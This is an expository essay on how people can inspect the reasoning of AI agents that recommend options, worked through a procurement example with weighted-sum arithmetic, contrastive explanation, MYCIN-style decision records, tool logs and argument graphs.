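# Inspecting the reasoning of AI agents that recommend options to human decision-makers

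## Background: agents that recommend, agents that summarise, and what inspection means

A recommending agent is an AI system that gathers information and ranks, shortlists or names options for a person who makes the decision. Inspecting its reasoning means using what the agent exposes to work out how it reached its choice and whether that choice is sound. Much of the recent argument about this comes from purchasing, where people often have to choose one option based on many long documents.

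Suppose a company is hiring a firm to clean its offices, and a manager asks an AI agent to summarise the bids. The agent writes half a page on each bidder, covering price, staffing, insurance and references. It may misreport a bid or leave out something important, but a patient reader can find either fault by comparing the summary with the bids.

Then the manager asks the agent which firm to hire. Using the same folder, the agent returns one name and a paragraph of reasons. Even if every fact in that paragraph is correct, the advice can still be bad. The agent may have given price far more weight than the company would, or dropped a good bidder before the comparison began. Rereading the bids won't reveal this, because they don't show how the agent weighed them.

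The software was a summarising agent when it condensed the bids and a recommending agent when it named a firm. A summarising agent is an AI system that condenses or organises information without recommending an option. The terms describe jobs, and the same software can do both.

The line between summarising and recommending is less clear in practice than in the definitions. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026), an article on how US agencies might use AI to evaluate bids, describes a hypothetical agency that receives twenty proposals of several hundred pages each and has an AI tool summarise them. People still read the proposals and assign the ratings. But a bidder complains that the summaries left out its main technical strengths, and the evaluators struggle to explain why the tool prioritised some points over others. Nobody asked the tool for a recommendation,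 but its omissions could affect the outcome. The article ranks summarising among the lower-risk uses, well below a tool that proposes which technical points set one bidder above another.

Recommending may also be harder for the software. Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, which reports on research in the *Journal of Business Logistics*, cautions that a system can be extremely good at telling whether a supplier meets minimum requirements but much less reliable at telling which supplier is better.

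In both jobs, the agent does not sign the contract. An agent that chose the cleaning firm and placed the order unasked would be at a different level on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The scale grades agents by the user's remaining role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the work and must approve the agent's suggestions before it carries them out, while an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability, so a very capable agent can still be limited to recommending.

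Although the person makes the final decision, such an agent may make many earlier ones without asking. It may browse for an hour, decide which websites to believe and discard half the candidates before the person sees any of its output.

### Models, tools and chains of thought

A language model is a computer program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It generates text by repeatedly computing which fragments are likely to follow and adding one of them. Further training adapts it to answer questions and follow instructions.

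Feng and colleagues define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. It acts through pieces of software called tools. In the cleaning case, the model writes a request to open a file, and the surrounding program opens it and adds the contents to the text the model is continuing. The model may then search the web for news of a bidder or run a short calculation on the prices. This cycle repeats until the model writes its answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". Feng and colleagues' definition suits recommending agents better because it leaves open how much the user takes part.

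Before it answers, a model often writes out intermediate steps, such as what the manager seems to want, which bids lack insurance and how the remaining prices compare. This text is its chain of thought. It can affect the answer because the model continues from what it has already written. But the model produces each word through a huge number of arithmetical operations, and nothing in the way it works guarantees that the words describe what those operations did. Developers also control whether a user sees all of the chain of thought, a shortened version or none of it. The term "stated reasons" covers whatever the agent says in support of its recommendation, whether in its chain of thought or in its answer.

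### Four stages of automation

Engineers were sorting machines by how much they leave to people long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then divided the work that a machine might take over into four classes, which the cleaning contract illustrates:

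1. Information acquisition: the system collects the bids and picks out the relevant pages.
2. Information analysis: it combines them into an account of what each firm offers.
3. Decision and action selection: it ranks the firms or names one.
4. Action implementation: it sends the order.

Summarising is part of information analysis, and recommending is part of decision selection. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system may be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. A typical recommending agent does nearly all the acquisition and analysis, part of the selection and none of the implementation. It does less of the selection when it gives the manager a shortlist of five than when it gives a single name.

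Each stage feeds the next, so a recommendation can have any fault a summary can have, plus faults of its own. The person's task changes too. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and experiments with older kinds of automation suggest that people cope worse with failures when the machine selects an option than when it only analyses information.

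Designers can use the same division to decide which tasks to give a language model. idw's *Accountable AI* (2026), a press release on a German science news service, describes a supplier-selection framework from Constructor University. A language model interprets the purchasing request, organises the suppliers' evidence and explains the results in ordinary language. It may also formulate possible actions, but explicit rules and human oversight determine which go ahead. Most of the model's work is therefore analysis, and anyone checking how the framework reached a result can start from written rules.

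The four stages have critics. In a 2020 paper available through STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman granted that they refine the older scale but objected that they still imply that full automation is the goal. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered a different critic, Kaber, who had doubted the model's usefulness to designers. Neither criticism seriously weakens the stages as a way to distinguish a summary from a recommendation, and this use doesn't assume that every system should reach the fourth stage.

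### Faithful reasons and checkable reasons

Inspectability is the extent to which a person or checker can tell, from what an agent exposes, how it chose and whether the choice is sound. In *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) set a similar requirement, that an agent expose its "inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions" at a depth that informs oversight and builds trust. But a fluent paragraph may raise a manager's trust without helping the manager oversee the agent. They also concede that a better-performing agent may be more of a black box.

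For a recommendation, "reasoning" has to include the option set, meaning all the options the agent could have recommended, even those it dropped early. It also has to include the criteria (the qualities by which the agent judged the options) and their weights (how much each one counted).

Even a full set of stated reasons can be strong on faithfulness and weak on verifiability, or the reverse. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasons match what drove the recommendation. Verifiability is how easily a reader can use them to check whether the recommendation is right.

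An agent might run a statistical program over thousands of old service records and recommend the cleaning firm with the fewest predicted missed shifts. If it gives that prediction as its reason, the reason is faithful, because the agent based its choice on the prediction. But the manager has neither the records nor the training to rerun the program, and has to take the prediction on trust.

Now suppose the company's policy is to hire the cheapest insured bidder. The agent names a firm and states that it is insured and the cheapest. The manager confirms both points in two minutes, and the recommendation is right. But the agent chose the firm because its bid came first in the folder. If a different bid had come first, the agent would have named that firm and given some other plausible reason.

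Reordering the folder is a counterfactual test, which means changing one detail of the input and running the agent again to see whether the recommendation changes. Reading the original answer would not have revealed the influence of the order. If the advice was right, that influence hardly matters for this month's contract. It matters a good deal for a company that plans to use the agent on every contract, because the agent will go wrong when the best bid is further down the folder, and someone will have to catch the mistake each time.

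### Who inspects, and what they need

The decision-maker inspects the agent's reasoning before choosing, usually with little time. The danger is overreliance, or accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. Decision-makers need reasons they can check in the time they have, and enough information about the alternatives to prefer one of them. National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* cites the US federal purchasing rule that the official who selects the winning bid must exercise "independent judgment" and document the decision.

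An auditor arrives later and may review hundreds of decisions. If the auditor asks the agent to explain an old recommendation, the agent produces a new explanation, which is poor evidence of what happened at the time. The auditor therefore depends on a decision record, which is a stored account of the options, criteria, weights, evidence, rejections and final ranking behind one recommendation. *Evaluating contract bids with AI?* (Smalley, 2026) proposes testing whether an organisation could produce, this week and without warning, a record and an explanation of a decision it made six months ago. Smalley works for Seekr, which sells AI to the defence sector, and so has an interest in the result, but the test is fair. George Mason University adds to the record which of the tool's outputs the evaluators accepted and which they rejected. Without this information, an auditor could reconstruct the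 advice but not know how people used it.

People affected by a decision have narrower questions about the agent's reasoning and fewer ways to answer them. A losing bidder wants to know how the agent assessed its bid, whether it treated rival bids the same way, and how to challenge the result. TRAX International, a contractor, sued after losing a US Army contract worth about $450 million for work at White Sands Missile Range. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026), TRAX alleged that one weakness the Army cited in its evaluation was an AI hallucination, meaning a plausible invention, with made-up references to TRAX's proposal. TRAX also complained that the record did not show whether a person or the AI tool had identified the strengths that the Army credited to the winner.

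The Army answered that its AI reports were an unusable test and had played no part in the decision. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, the Court of Federal Claims held that the reports belonged in the record because officials had considered them during the procurement, whether or not they had relied on them. The court found that several passages in the Army's evaluation of a third bidder matched the AI text almost sentence for sentence. TRAX still lost, because the evaluations of TRAX and the winner overlapped only minimally with the AI text, and TRAX could not trace any actual error in the findings it disputed to the AI. The challenge required access to the agent's output, but a challenger also needs enough detail to show that a particular flaw affected the result.

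Another model can do some of the inspecting. *A Hybrid AI Framework for Automating High-Stakes Procurement Workflows* describes a working system in which one language-model agent turns attachments into structured data, a second checks the data against business rules, and a third writes the rationale for the outcome. Such a checker needs structured data and explicit rules, but it can review every case, which no auditor has time to do. Its verdict is still the output of a language model, so someone has to test the checker too. Because a different agent writes the rationale, a clear rationale does not by itself establish what decided the case.

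### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what information a reader would need to check a choice, given assumptions about the reader and the task. Finding out whether real readers use that information requires empirical study. A system design can show that engineers can produce a decision record, but not that the record is accurate or that it improves decisions.

Tests on models are most directly relevant to faithfulness. Researchers can change one detail, rerun the agent many times and compare its stated reasons with what influenced the recommendation. These tests involve no human decision-maker, so they don't show whether anyone would notice a mismatch.

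To isolate what a recommendation does to the quality of decisions, researchers need experiments in which some participants see only information and others see a recommendation, or in which the reasons vary. They also need a defensible standard for a good decision. *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered AI* (2023) argues that researchers should make the decision problem explicit and make sure participants understand it the same way the researchers do when they analyse the answers. That is easier with a quiz than with a cleaning contract, where reasonable managers may want different things.

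In field studies, researchers observe people doing real work with real consequences, but can seldom separate the agent's influence from everything else going on in the organisation. Legal rules and court cases determine what organisations must disclose and to whom. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out whether disclosure helps anyone make a better choice.

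## What a recommendation must expose that a summary need not

A reader who compares a summary with its sources can check its framing as well as its accuracy and coverage. "The firm missed four shifts last year" and "the firm covered 98% of its shifts" may both be accurate but leave different impressions.

A recommendation adds a set of options, criteria and weights for those criteria, which the sources don't determine. To choose a firm, the agent also needs a score for each firm on each criterion, some idea of how uncertain the scores are, and a rule for combining them.

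### The weighted sum

The simplest rule for choosing is to recommend the option with the highest sum of weight times score. A guide from the British civil service, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), gives this as the standard form:

V(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a)

Here a is one option and n is the number of criteria. The score s₁(a) measures how well option a does on the first criterion, and higher scores are better. The weight w₁ is the first criterion's share of the total weight, so the weights add up to 1. V(a) is the option's total score, and the rule is to recommend the option with the highest total.

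Suppose three suppliers bid for the cleaning contract, and the agent scores each from 0 to 10 on price, reliability and speed. A high price score means a low price, and speed means how soon the supplier could start.

| Supplier | Price (weight 0.5) | Reliability (weight 0.3) | Speed (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 |

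A's total is 4.5 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 7.2, so the agent recommends A. (The Government Analysis Function would keep price out of the sum and set total benefit against cost afterwards. The example includes it because the arithmetic works the same way for any criterion.)

A leads by only 0.1. Moving an amount d of weight from price to reliability lowers A's total by 4d and raises B's by 3d, so the lead disappears when 7d = 0.1, or when d is about 0.0143. With a shift of 0.015, B wins by 7.145 to 7.14. Hardly any manager could say whether price deserves 50% of the decision or 48.5%, so an honest agent would report that A and B are level and that the manager has to choose between a lower price and better reliability.

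Analysts already calculate reversal points like this one. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) does so for all 3,570 pairs of 85 retired coal sites in the United States. For each pair and each criterion, the method divides the gap between the two totals by the gap between the two scores on that criterion, then expresses the result as a percentage of the criterion's weight. For A and B, changing one weight at a time puts B ahead if price loses 6.7% of its weight, reliability gains 8.3%, or speed gains 50%, so the weight on price is the first one to argue about.

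### How a choice can go wrong when every sentence is true

The agent might support its choice by writing, truthfully, that A is the cheapest of the three, has an acceptable record and can start next month. If speed had a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, C would win with 7.6, against 7.2 for B and 6.4 for A, and the agent could write an equally true paragraph about how quickly C can start. With the right weights any of the three can win, and checking the facts will not show the manager that the weights determined the choice.

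The example also has a Supplier D, which scores 8, 8 and 7. Its total under the original weights is 7.8, well ahead of A. The agent dropped D early, perhaps because it couldn't open the file containing D's price list. Comparing A with B, however carefully, would not reveal this, and neither would testing the weights, which would only show the manager that A and B are close. D's lead over A is also much less sensitive to the weights than A's lead over B. With speed held at 0.2, price would need a weight above 0.65 before A overtook D.

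There are good reasons to drop options early. Under the Government Analysis Function's guide, analysts can set a minimum for a criterion and screen out any option below it. They can also remove a dominated option, meaning one that another option beats on every criterion. None of A, B or C dominates D, so a manager who could see D's scores would know to ask what minimum it had failed. Even dominance can mislead if a criterion is missing. In the guide's example, two options look inferior on every benefit, but the analysts shouldn't discard them until they have considered cost.

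A manager who reads "price: 50%" in a recommendation also needs to know what the top and bottom of the price scale stand for, because the weight's effect depends on the difference between them. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on public spending, uses the example of buying a family car. If all the cars are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on the choice, even if it sounds like the most important criterion. But analysts often score the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100. A trivial difference in safety then becomes a gap of 100 points, which can determine which car is chosen if safety has a heavy weight. Swing weighting avoids this by basing each criterion's weight on how much the step from worst to best matters.

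Scores also contain judgements that readers can't see. In one of the Government Analysis Function's examples, raising a call centre's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds about 10. Experts can establish the number of calls as a fact, but the points depend on what the decision-makers want, and the guide assigns the two jobs to different roles. An agent that turns a firm's missed shifts into "reliability: 5" does both jobs. Small scoring errors also matter, because one point on any criterion changes a supplier's total by at least 0.2, twice A's lead over B.

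The worked example in the Treasury supplement contains an apparently accidental inconsistency, which a reader can find only because the supplement prints every score. Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5, and then a modest change of weights puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the table that collects the scores and 80 in the tables that apply the weights, with no explanation. With a score of 40, C would total 68.5 under the first weights and 75 under the second, and A would win both times.

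Finally, the rule for combining scores can change which option wins. A weighted sum lets a low price make up for poor reliability. If the company instead requires a reliability score of at least 6, A is eliminated and B wins among the original three. A weighted sum is also valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the level of a third. When people asked to compare two criteria answer "it depends", this condition may not hold. For example, a manager might value an early start highly in a reliable firm but hardly at all in one that seldom turns up.

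A language model that recommends a supplier in prose may never have computed a weighted sum, so any weights it reports afterwards may not reflect how it chose. The manager could still use them to redo the arithmetic and check whether the recommendation follows from priorities the company accepts.

### What each kind of agent has to expose

Each of these faults points to something that the reader must be able to see. For a summary, the list is shorter.

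| Item | Summarising agent | Recommending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | What it read, with a reference for each claim | The same |
| Omissions | What kinds of material it left out | The same, plus every option it found and the reason for each rejection |
| Criteria | How it decided what was relevant | The qualities by which it compared options, and who chose them |
| Weights | None, unless it orders material by merit | The weight of each criterion and the range from worst to best that it covers |
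| Scores | None; it reports the facts | Each option's score on each criterion, with the fact behind it |
| Uncertainty | Where sources conflict or are silent | The same, plus whether plausible errors would change the choice |
| Rule for choosing | None | Any minimum standards, and how it combined the scores |
| Reversal point | None | The smallest change in a weight or score that produces a different winner |

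Summaries also involve choices. An agent that reduces several hundred pages to half a page has to leave out nearly everything, and in George Mason University's hypothetical case the omissions included a bidder's main strengths. This is why the middle column lists omissions and the test of relevance. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly such selection steers people.

A summary must meet more of the requirements in the right-hand column when the reader will use it to choose. A summary that covers A, B and C but omits D removes D from consideration, so the agent should disclose the full option set. It should also report the same criteria for every option, because a manager who learns only A's price and B's missed shifts can't compare the two. If the agent lists the suppliers from best to worst, it has made a recommendation, whatever the page is called, and should disclose the weights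 and the rule behind the ranking. An unranked summary doesn't need these, because showing each supplier's price and attendance record side by side leaves the manager to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Explaining why A and not B

With twenty bids and ten criteria, the scores alone would number two hundred, far too many for a manager to review in ten minutes. Philosophical work on explanation is of some help in choosing what to show first.

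Many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that didn't happen the foil, and observed that a cause may explain an event relative to one foil but not another. If Johnson took steroids and Christie didn't, the steroids explain why Johnson rather than Christie won the race, but not why Johnson beat someone else who also took them. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. By this standard, "A is fully insured" doesn't explain why the agent preferred A to B if B is fully insured too.

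Lipton admitted that the account was too simple. Real cases usually contain several differences, some of which work against each other, and he left open how to handle them. In a weighted sum, the differences can be compared by size, which is the gap between the two options' scores on a criterion multiplied by that criterion's weight.

| Comparison | Price | Reliability | Speed | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
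| A rather than B | +1.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| A rather than C | +2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| A rather than D | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The agent recommended A over B because A's price advantage just outweighs its worse reliability and slower start. The scores don't explain why it recommended A over D, so the reason for that choice lies in the filter.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to computer scientists by surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Miller found that people generally want contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), but often don't state the foil. For example, "she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain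 either.

Contrastive answers can also be much shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs, whereas a complete explanation would have to cover wings, eyes and everything else that makes a beetle. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that the explainer needs to know only the causes that bear on the contrast. Lipton illustrates the practical value with a car belching black smoke. The owner wants to know why the car is smoking instead of running normally, but a full causal account would include much that also keeps the engine running.

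Someone has to choose the foil, however. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that existing techniques usually take the nearest alternative that would change the model's decision, and argues for using the answer the decision-maker had in mind instead. In the cleaning case, the agent's runner-up is B, but a manager who has worked happily with D wants to hear about D. An agent that picks its own foil could also compare A with C, report a comfortable lead of 1.1, and omit the near tie with B. It is safer to let the manager choose the foil, including from the options the agent dropped.

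Miller also warns that a justification argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing the process that led to it, and that an explainer who wants to win trust may favour a persuasive answer over the true cause. A contrastive paragraph can have either fault. Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. Some questions call for the whole causal chain. An auditor's questions often will, so a short contrast for the manager can't replace the full list.

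### When the reader can verify the choice

A manager who can see why the agent ranked A above B still has to judge whether A is the right choice. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. Their standard was complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

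Their main illustration is a maze. The AI reports that a path to the exit exists and highlights it. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking a highlighted one takes seconds, so the person can accept the correct answers and work only on the rest. Even an AI that is usually wrong is useful if its answers can be checked this way. Suppose the AI is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's answer in that 10% of cases and gets 80% of the remaining 90% right, for a total of 82%.

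Fok and Weld contrasted this with explanations that describe how the AI reached its answer, such as highlighting the words that most influenced its verdict on a film review. The highlights can accurately show what influenced the verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and the team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the team didn't outperform both. In the remaining three, the team did outperform both, but with only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern, though striking, isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already known.

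In a variation on the maze that closely resembles a recommendation, there are three exits, and the AI names the one with the shortest route from the start. Fok and Weld predicted that showing the shortest path to all three exits would help the person check the answer, but that showing only the path to the named exit would not, since the person would still have to solve the maze for the other two. They didn't test this conjecture, but its logic is hard to fault, and it supports asking a recommending agent for its whole option set. The person would still have to trust the agent to some extent, because they can compare the three lengths at a glance but can't easily tell whether it looked hard enough for a short path to the exits it rejected. Similarly, an agent that recommends A over B may compare A's best offer with a careless reading of B's.

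A choice with no checkable right answer is a harder test for the argument. Fok and Weld used psychologists' distinction between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgemental tasks, which don't. They put loan decisions in the judgemental group, and choosing a supplier surely belongs there too. Read strictly, the argument would then imply that no explanation can help the manager much.

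Parts of the recommendation can be checked. The manager can confirm A's price from the bid and redo the sum. Finding supplier D in the folder would show that the list of options was incomplete, though finding no other supplier wouldn't show that it was complete. The weights can't be true or false, but the manager can say whether they reflect the company's priorities. Together, these checks can establish that A is the best of the listed suppliers given these scores and priorities. They can't establish that A is best without qualification, and no explanation could. Some of the scores are also forecasts, and a firm with an excellent record may still fail next year.

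Arguments on both sides may also help decision-makers who cannot verify a recommendation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could not check an AI's answers. Arguments on both sides made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while one-sided explanations mostly made them more likely to accept the answers.

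Researchers also have trouble measuring reliance on AI when a decision has no right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Nobody can score managers on that ability where reasonable managers would weigh price differently. Fok and Weld preferred to ask whether the person relied on the AI when it could be expected to do better than the person. This avoids blaming a manager for bad luck, but it still requires a standard for "better", which people who weigh the criteria differently won't share.

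### Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices

A company could try to learn an agent's priorities without relying on the agent's own account, by giving it many sets of options and recording what it picks. Kops and Tsakas (2026) worked out when this is possible in *Choice via AI*. A strange pick is hard to interpret because the agent's priorities may differ from the company's, or the agent may have misread the options. In their example, an agent asked for an interesting paper from the economics literature returns one from a political science journal.

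In this model, someone gives the agent a menu S of options. The agent turns it into an interpreted menu I(S), which may leave out some of the real options and include others that were never in S. It then picks the option it ranks highest in I(S). An observer sees S and the pick, but not I(S).

The model makes one basic assumption, called monotonicity. If menu S is part of a larger menu T, then I(S) is part of I(T), so whatever the agent considers in a short list, it still considers when the list grows. Suppose the agent picks B from a menu of B and C, and A from a menu of A, B and C. It must have considered B in the first menu, so it also considered B in the second. Since it picked A from the second menu, it prefers A to B.

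Kops and Tsakas prove that, under monotonicity, such inferences and chains of them reveal everything that can be known about the agent's preferences. If the chains form a loop, with A above B and B above A, no stable preference combined with monotonic misreading could have produced the picks. If they don't, at least one such combination fits the picks, and usually more than one does. In one of their three-option examples, the complete set of picks shows only that the agent prefers x to y, and z could rank anywhere. An agent's recommendations can therefore match a manager's wishes every time even though its preferences differ from the manager's.

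Kops and Tsakas get a stronger result by also assuming that I(S) is part of I(T) only when S is part of T. They show that the agent's misreading must then be a consistent relabelling, in which it takes each option for exactly one option and never takes two for the same one. An observer can work out the labels by offering one option at a time, and can then recover the whole ranking. Such an agent may still recommend something that isn't on the menu.

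If all we know about an agent is that it always picks from the menu, its picks reveal nothing about its preferences, because it may have considered only the option it picked each time. Its picks become informative if its consideration is also monotonic, meaning that it keeps considering an option when the list grows. Offered one supplier, such an agent has to consider that supplier, so it must also consider it in every longer list that includes it. It therefore reads every menu correctly, and its picks reveal its full ranking. Its choices then satisfy a classic test of rationality in economics: if it ever picks x when y is available, it never picks y when x is available.

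It is doubtful that real agents meet the monotonicity condition, because an agent may notice D in a list of two and overlook it in a list of twenty, which the condition rules out. If the agent picks D when offered D alone, and A when offered all four suppliers, the model implies that it prefers A to D. But the agent may never have considered D among the four. Offering only A and D would help. If the agent now picks D, its picks contradict each other, and the manager knows that something is wrong, though not whether the agent missed D earlier or is simply inconsistent.

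Watching the agent's choices also requires many observations, because the theorems take as given its pick from every possible menu, and twenty bids make more than a million menus. The theorems also assume that the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu, which language models often don't. Kops and Tsakas leave random choice to later work. Even a complete ranking would not reveal the weights. Moving 0.01 of weight from price to reliability leaves all four suppliers in the same order, so the manager could not learn which weights the agent had used from any number of questions about these four.

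## Building a record of how the choice was made

Since a company can't work out an agent's weights by watching what it picks, it needs an agent that stores them. Since the 1970s, programmers have built advice systems that keep such records. These systems are good evidence of what engineers can build, but they don't show that people decide better with them. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* observes that after the early program MYCIN introduced computer-based explanations, people assumed that all such systems needed them, although no theory justified their use.

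### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, helped physicians identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules obtained from experts. To identify an organism, the program looked for rules that could determine its identity, then for the facts those rules needed, and asked the physician for any fact it couldn't deduce.

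At each question the physician could type WHY or HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce an exchange that starts when the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital:

1. The physician types WHY. The program prints its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and three facts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, and can live with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply. If the infection did not start in hospital, Rule 037 gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family.
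2. The physician types WHY again. The program moves up a level and prints Rule 003, which uses the category to determine the organism's identity.
3. The physician types HOW and the number of the fact about oxygen. The program prints that Rule 027 supported it with strength 0.8, and supported a rival conclusion with strength 0.2.
4. The physician types HOW and the number of the staining result. The program replies that the physician supplied it, in answer to question 11.

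The program assembled these answers from its rules and from a log called the history tree. For every goal, the log recorded which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. A physician could therefore ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus and learn why the rules pointing to it had failed. The cleaning manager needed this kind of record to find out what happened to Supplier D.

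MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it printed the same rules it ran, but they were harder to verify. A physician could see that Rule 037 contributed 0.8 but not why the figure was 0.8 or why the rule held. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules compress underlying models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can support them. Stanford researchers who reused the explanations to teach students were surprised by how little the explanations achieved. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so it left no evidence about whether the WHY and HOW commands improved treatment.

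A language model has no equivalent of Rule 037, since none of the billions of numbers inside it represents a medical fact or a purchasing policy. If a manager asks why it recommended A, it has nothing to look up unless somebody has set up a record of how it made the choice.

### Explaining a weighted sum

MYCIN's rules dealt mostly with what was true of a patient. In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) planned a similar facility for choices between options, using a weighted sum. Klein first asked twelve computer operators at an IBM research centre to rank some options and justify the ranking. They tended to mention only the differences between the two options they were comparing. For example, one operator answered "cost!" when asked why waiting for a repair was better than installing a new printer.

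Klein expressed this habit as arithmetic. In the main example, a large file is blocking a print queue because the printer it needs has broken down. The program recommends moving the file to its owner's disk storage instead of printing it on expensive paper. Each figure below is a weight multiplied by a score.

| | Operator's time | Owner's waiting time | Right format | Cost | Time to clear queue | Total |
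|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to disk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Expensive printing | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.05 |

To answer WHY, the program would collect the winner's advantages, largest first, until they outweighed all its disadvantages. Cost alone (0.12) doesn't outweigh the longer wait (0.15), so the program would add the time to clear the queue and print both advantages. The answer would omit the owner's longer wait, the largest difference in the table. A separate WHY NOT command would give the main points on each side. I would make WHY NOT the default for a purchasing manager, who often most needs to know a choice's disadvantages.

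The 1987 exchanges were hypothetical. Klein's *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems* (2013) describes a program, VIRTUS, that implements many of the ideas. A user who found an explanation unconvincing could correct the weight or score behind it and get a new choice and explanation. Klein and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's creator, also published the approach in a 1994 paper.

*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (1988) presents a method for explaining medical advice without showing the formulas, probabilities or utilities behind it, and suggests that clinicians may find these explanations more persuasive. Clinicians may also find them harder to dispute, since they can't challenge a probability they aren't shown.

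### Chains of thought, source links and tool logs

The easiest way to reveal something about a language model's reasoning is to display its chain of thought, since the model has already written it. Some providers return a summary instead. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and withheld the original, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons.

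Summarizing an agent's reasoning can remove information. The agent might note in the original that D's price list wouldn't open, while the summary mentions only a comparison of "the available bids". An auditor who has only the summary wouldn't know about the problem with D's price list. Even the full text may not match what drove the choice, and investigating that requires tests on models.

Source links let readers trace facts back to the bids. A typical system splits the bids into short passages, gives each an identifier and tells the model to attach an identifier to every claim. Ordinary code turns the identifiers into links and can also check that quoted words occur in the passage. This gives readers much of what they need from a summary, but in a recommendation, a link can support the fact behind a score and not the score itself.

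When an agent uses tools, the program that carries out the model's requests can log each one with its time and result, without relying on the model's account. In the cleaning case, the log would show a request for D's price list, an error message and no second attempt. That would reveal the missing supplier even if the agent never mentioned D. But a log can't show how the model used a file after opening it.

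A useful decision record also includes the instructions, the model version, and copies of the web pages, since the pages change. D'Oro and colleagues deliberately leave such details to developers. Their framework specifies what an agent should expose, but not how to build or display it.

### Argument graphs

An argument graph comes closer to what MYCIN offered, because a fixed calculation on the graph produces the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built such a system for judging whether claims are true. It works in three steps:

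1. A language model writes an argument for the claim and an argument against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments, which gives seven statements in all.
2. The model rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1. The claim itself starts with a score b, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. Ordinary code combines the ratings, and the system accepts the claim if its final score is above 0.5.

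The code first merges the arguments on each side. Arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ have a combined strength of

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If the supporting side has combined strength s and the attacking side a, the final score is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) when s is at least a, and b − b(a − s) when a is larger.

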